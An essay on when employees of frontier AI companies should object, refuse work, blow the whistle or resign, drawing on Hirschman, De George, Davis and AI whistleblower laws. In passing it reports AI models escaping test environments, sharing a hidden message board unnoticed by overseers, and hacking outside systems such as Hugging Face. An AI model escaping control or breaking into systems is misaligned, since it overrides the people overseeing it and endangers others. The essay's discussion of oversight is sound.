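Suppose the security engineer notices at once that the company has moved her team to product work. She could resign the same day, or stay and try to get the decision reversed. On the earlier invented figures, the new work adds 3 units of risk a year, so three months of arguing while she goes on doing it adds 0.75 units. If she wins, she returns to work that removes 2 units a year. Assuming she then stays for two years, she removes 4 units. With a chance *p* of winning, staying to argue does more good than harm if

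4*p* > 0.75

which requires *p* to be above about 19%. Her chance probably falls each time the company says no, so she can't keep giving herself another three months. If she can refuse the product work while she argues, she adds almost no harm, and even a small chance of success is worth trying for.

An employee may also learn that others at the company are doing something wrong. For example, a researcher who studies deception in models might discover that another team left a failed test out of a published safety report. Her own work still reduces the risk, so she may have good reason to stay. But she would start to share responsibility for the omission if she let the company use her results to support the report. At the least, she has to keep her work out of the report and tell someone who can correct it. If nobody corrects it, her duty to the public depends on how dangerous the omission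 is.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that stops people from leaving at once and so gives them a reason to complain first.

An employee's objection gets much of its force from the possibility that she will resign. A manager can safely ignore an objection from someone who will stay whatever happens, but ignoring it is riskier if she might leave and would be hard to replace. An engineer with savings therefore has more influence than an equally worried colleague who is clearly waiting for his shares to vest.

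But if leaving is too easy, the people who would complain most may go. Hirschman got this idea from Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. He reasoned that the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, and the railway could afford to lose them because the state covered its losses. A frontier AI company with eager investors may find it just as easy to lose its most worried staff. Suppose 30 of its 300 researchers would object to an unsafe release. If 15 of those 30 resign, and one in ten of their replacements would object, the company would have only 16 or 17 objectors.

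OpenAI has lost groups of safety-focused staff more than once. 80,000 Hours notes that seven staff left to start Anthropic three years before the superalignment resignations, a departure related to their different views on safety. Unlike customers who switch to an existing competitor, they also created a new one.

An employee who leaves can still be harmed by what the company builds, which is a reason to stay and argue. But Hirschman warned that the worse such an organisation becomes, the more its worried members feel they must stay to prevent something worse still. He cited American officials who had doubts about the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, listened politely, felt they had considered the other side, and carried on. An AI employee in this position should ask herself when her objections last changed a decision.

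### From a private objection to an open resignation

Raising the matter with a manager usually requires the least sacrifice, but whether it works depends partly on the manager's power. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that ethics reviewers can lose influence while keeping their committees and job titles. They may be allowed only to advise, or may see a product too late to change it. The study relies on company documents and public reports, which rarely mention objections that succeeded quietly, so it can't show how often reviewers fail. It does suggest finding out who can delay a release and reaching that person before the company sets the date. 80,000 Hours adds that someone who argues badly may convince colleagues that the case for caution is weak.

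Declining a task is more disruptive than objecting to it, because a manager has to find someone else to do it. Refusing keeps the employee from taking part in wrongdoing but may not prevent it. A refusal has more effect if the company needs that particular employee, for example because a release requires her signature. California law protects people who refuse to break the law, but generally not those who refuse lawful work they consider dangerous.

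Acting with colleagues spreads the risk and makes a threat to leave more serious. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees joined the threat to leave that brought Sam Altman back as chief executive in 2023. The threat was serious because they could have followed him to Microsoft and OpenAI was worth little without them. But they used their power against the board that was meant to restrain the chief executive, so the episode is not evidence that staff will use it for safety.

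An employee who reports to a regulator can describe a danger without telling criminals or rival companies about it. But she may lose her career at the company if her employer guesses that she made the report, and the regulator may do nothing. She should talk to a lawyer before copying any documents, since a court could judge the copying separately from the report.

Going public is even harder on an employee, and she can't take it back. She may also do harm herself if she reveals a way around a model's safeguards.

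A quiet resignation ends the employee's own contribution, which is enough if her only problem is that she shouldn't be doing the work. Her colleagues may assume she got a better offer. If she knows about a danger that others don't, leaving quietly doesn't warn them, and she loses the access she needs to monitor it. By resigning openly, as Jacob Coxon did, she can explain her reasons, though this will do some harm to her friendships and job prospects. This order won't suit everyone, since a rich employee, for example, may find it easier to leave quietly than to spend a year arguing with people she likes.

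### When an employee may or must go public

The philosopher Richard De George developed the best-known conditions for whistleblowing, partly in response to the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. He thinks an employee may go public if the first three conditions hold, and must do so if all five hold:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
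2. The employee has reported the danger to her immediate superior.
3. If that achieved nothing, she has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.
4. She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

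These conditions work best for a known defect. Suppose instead that a tester finds that a new model escaped from its test environment in 3 of 50 runs, and that the company plans to leave this out of its published safety report. She thinks there is a 5% chance that releasing the model will lead to deaths. It makes more sense to count exposing people to a serious risk as a harm than to read the first condition literally. A literal reading would forbid her to go public, because the model probably won't kill anyone, but it would also forbid an engineer to warn the public about a 5% chance of a reactor meltdown. If the tester raises the problem with her managers and the board and they do nothing, she may go public.

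Whether she meets the fourth condition depends on what she claims. She can't prove the 5%, but she can prove that the model escaped three times and that the report doesn't mention the escapes. An observer who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense could still agree that the company concealed an important result. If the company had disclosed the escapes and released the model anyway, she would have no secret to reveal and would only be disagreeing with the company about the risk.

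She may still doubt that speaking would change anything, particularly if a rival is about to release a similar model. De George would then permit her to go public but not require it.

Some critics think De George excuses too many people from going public. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. They couldn't prove it, and their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard. De George's fourth condition would not have required the engineers to go public, and his third would have left them little time to do so.

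Michael Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), objects that De George treats whistleblowers like bystanders who could prevent a harm, when most of them helped to produce it. He bases the duty to speak on complicity instead. An employee must speak if she has good reason to believe that her work will otherwise contribute to a serious wrong, even if speaking may not stop it. On this view, the pretraining engineer has a much stronger duty than the canteen manager.

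### Joining in order to raise the alarm

Some people want to work at a frontier AI company so that they can warn the world at a critical moment. Joe Rogero sympathises with this aim but doubts the plan would work. He expects companies to restrict their most sensitive information to senior researchers, and to do so more strictly as the stakes rise. He therefore thinks a newcomer is unlikely to learn more than people already inside, some of whom say privately that they would blow the whistle.

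He also thinks a whistleblower gets only one chance. Even if the company can't legally fire her, it can move her away from sensitive research, so she will be tempted to wait for stronger evidence until it is too late. And there may never be a moment when the danger becomes obvious. Rogero thinks that plenty of alarming evidence is already public, and that what alarms an insider may not convince a politician.

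One reply is that junior staff run tests and read records, so they sometimes see a problem before any executive does. OpenAI's models shared a message board for months before the company noticed, and an engineer of any rank might have found it by reading the right logs. An extra witness is useful even if she knows nothing new, as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks showed when they backed Coxon's account. They also showed that a person can warn the public without resigning. But they offered opinions, whereas Rogero's worry about having only one chance applies more to someone who reveals confidential evidence.

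Outsiders are easier to convince if a company has published rules. "They released a model that failed their own test" is easier to understand than "this model may be scheming against its developers". A regulator with technical staff is also easier to convince than the public.

These replies show that an employee should be ready to report, but not that she should take a job for that purpose. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she ever sees decisive evidence that nobody else would report, a 50% chance that she then acts in time, and a 20% chance that her warning changes the outcome. Her plan would then have a 1% chance of working. For someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, that chance is a small addition to the good she does every day, but someone who makes models more powerful would need it to outweigh years of harm.

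### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the things that frighten AI employees are legal. The table shows the main AI rules as they stood in late 2026.

| Law | Status | Whom it covers | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
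| EU Whistleblower Directive | Has applied to the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act that have happened or are very likely |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, security failures, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |

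Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees it protects. A pretraining engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job may therefore have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that for SB 53 to apply, the danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. Large developers must also let safety staff report anonymously and update them each month on their reports.

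The European rules cover more people. A worker can go directly to the authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. The directive also protects a worker who goes to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. The directive covers only breaches of the law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may be a breach. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but European law may not protect her job.

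The American bill would fill the largest gap, because it covers dangers even when no law is broken. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who warned the government that an OpenAI model might escape and reach Hugging Face. They think it is unclear whether existing law would protect that person. Unlike New York, most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

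Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and its text lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups have backed it. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, and that it was still pending in November. The bill would give whistleblowers six years to file a claim but, unlike the programme for securities fraud, would not reward them for reporting. If the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, there are signs that the next Congress might support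 such protections by veto-proof majorities.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that another federal bill, the proposed FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If the bill passes, employees who rely on California's SB 53 would need to check whether its whistleblower provisions still apply.

Even a good law helps an employee only after the company has retaliated, and the employee may struggle to prove why it did. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can tell who is right.

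### Acting together

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Two years later, staff at the frontier companies organised on a much larger scale. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. More than 1,300 people had signed by September.

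The letter's only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signers say that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz points out that they ask for preparations, not for a slower pace now. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague.

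Nobody had to defy an employer to sign the letter. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Fortune's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (September 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. This support makes the danger harder to dismiss, but it also makes the letter weak evidence of what staff would do against their managers' wishes. John Schulman of Thinking Machines came closer to making a demand of the companies, commenting that he would like them to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

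The response was quick but mostly verbal. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that within a day or so Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training, partly in response to the growing concern that had produced the letter. But break-ins by their models had become public at about the same time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributes OpenAI's pause to the attack on Hugging Face, so the letter might have changed nothing without the break-ins.

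OpenAI also began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra on 28 August, a month after the letter's launch. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed the letter, and he wrote in an essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The signers had addressed their request to the government, but in December 80,000 Hours described President Trump as strongly opposed to pacing the frontier and to any binding regulation of AI.

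### Whether objecting works

80,000 Hours thinks that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations probably make no difference in many cases and can backfire. The public record is too small to test this properly. It also leaves out warnings that managers quietly accepted, which may be the most common successes.

The clearest public success came when OpenAI dropped its exit agreements, after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign one and journalists published the terms. The agreements were written evidence that anyone could understand, and OpenAI gave up little by dropping them.

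Google's staff won a larger concession in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

Objections to the pace of AI development have a much weaker record. The resignations at OpenAI in 2024 didn't save the superalignment team. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic later delayed its next model. Coxon may have hastened this, but Amodei had already signed the July letter, and the company was also dealing with its own break-ins.

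An employee therefore has a better chance if she asks for one specific change that the company can realistically make and outsiders can check, such as adding the three escapes to the safety report. The security engineer's request to move her whole team back is harder to grant. If she can't honestly put her chance above 19% and can't refuse the product work in the meantime, she shouldn't stay three more months to make an argument she can put in her resignation letter.
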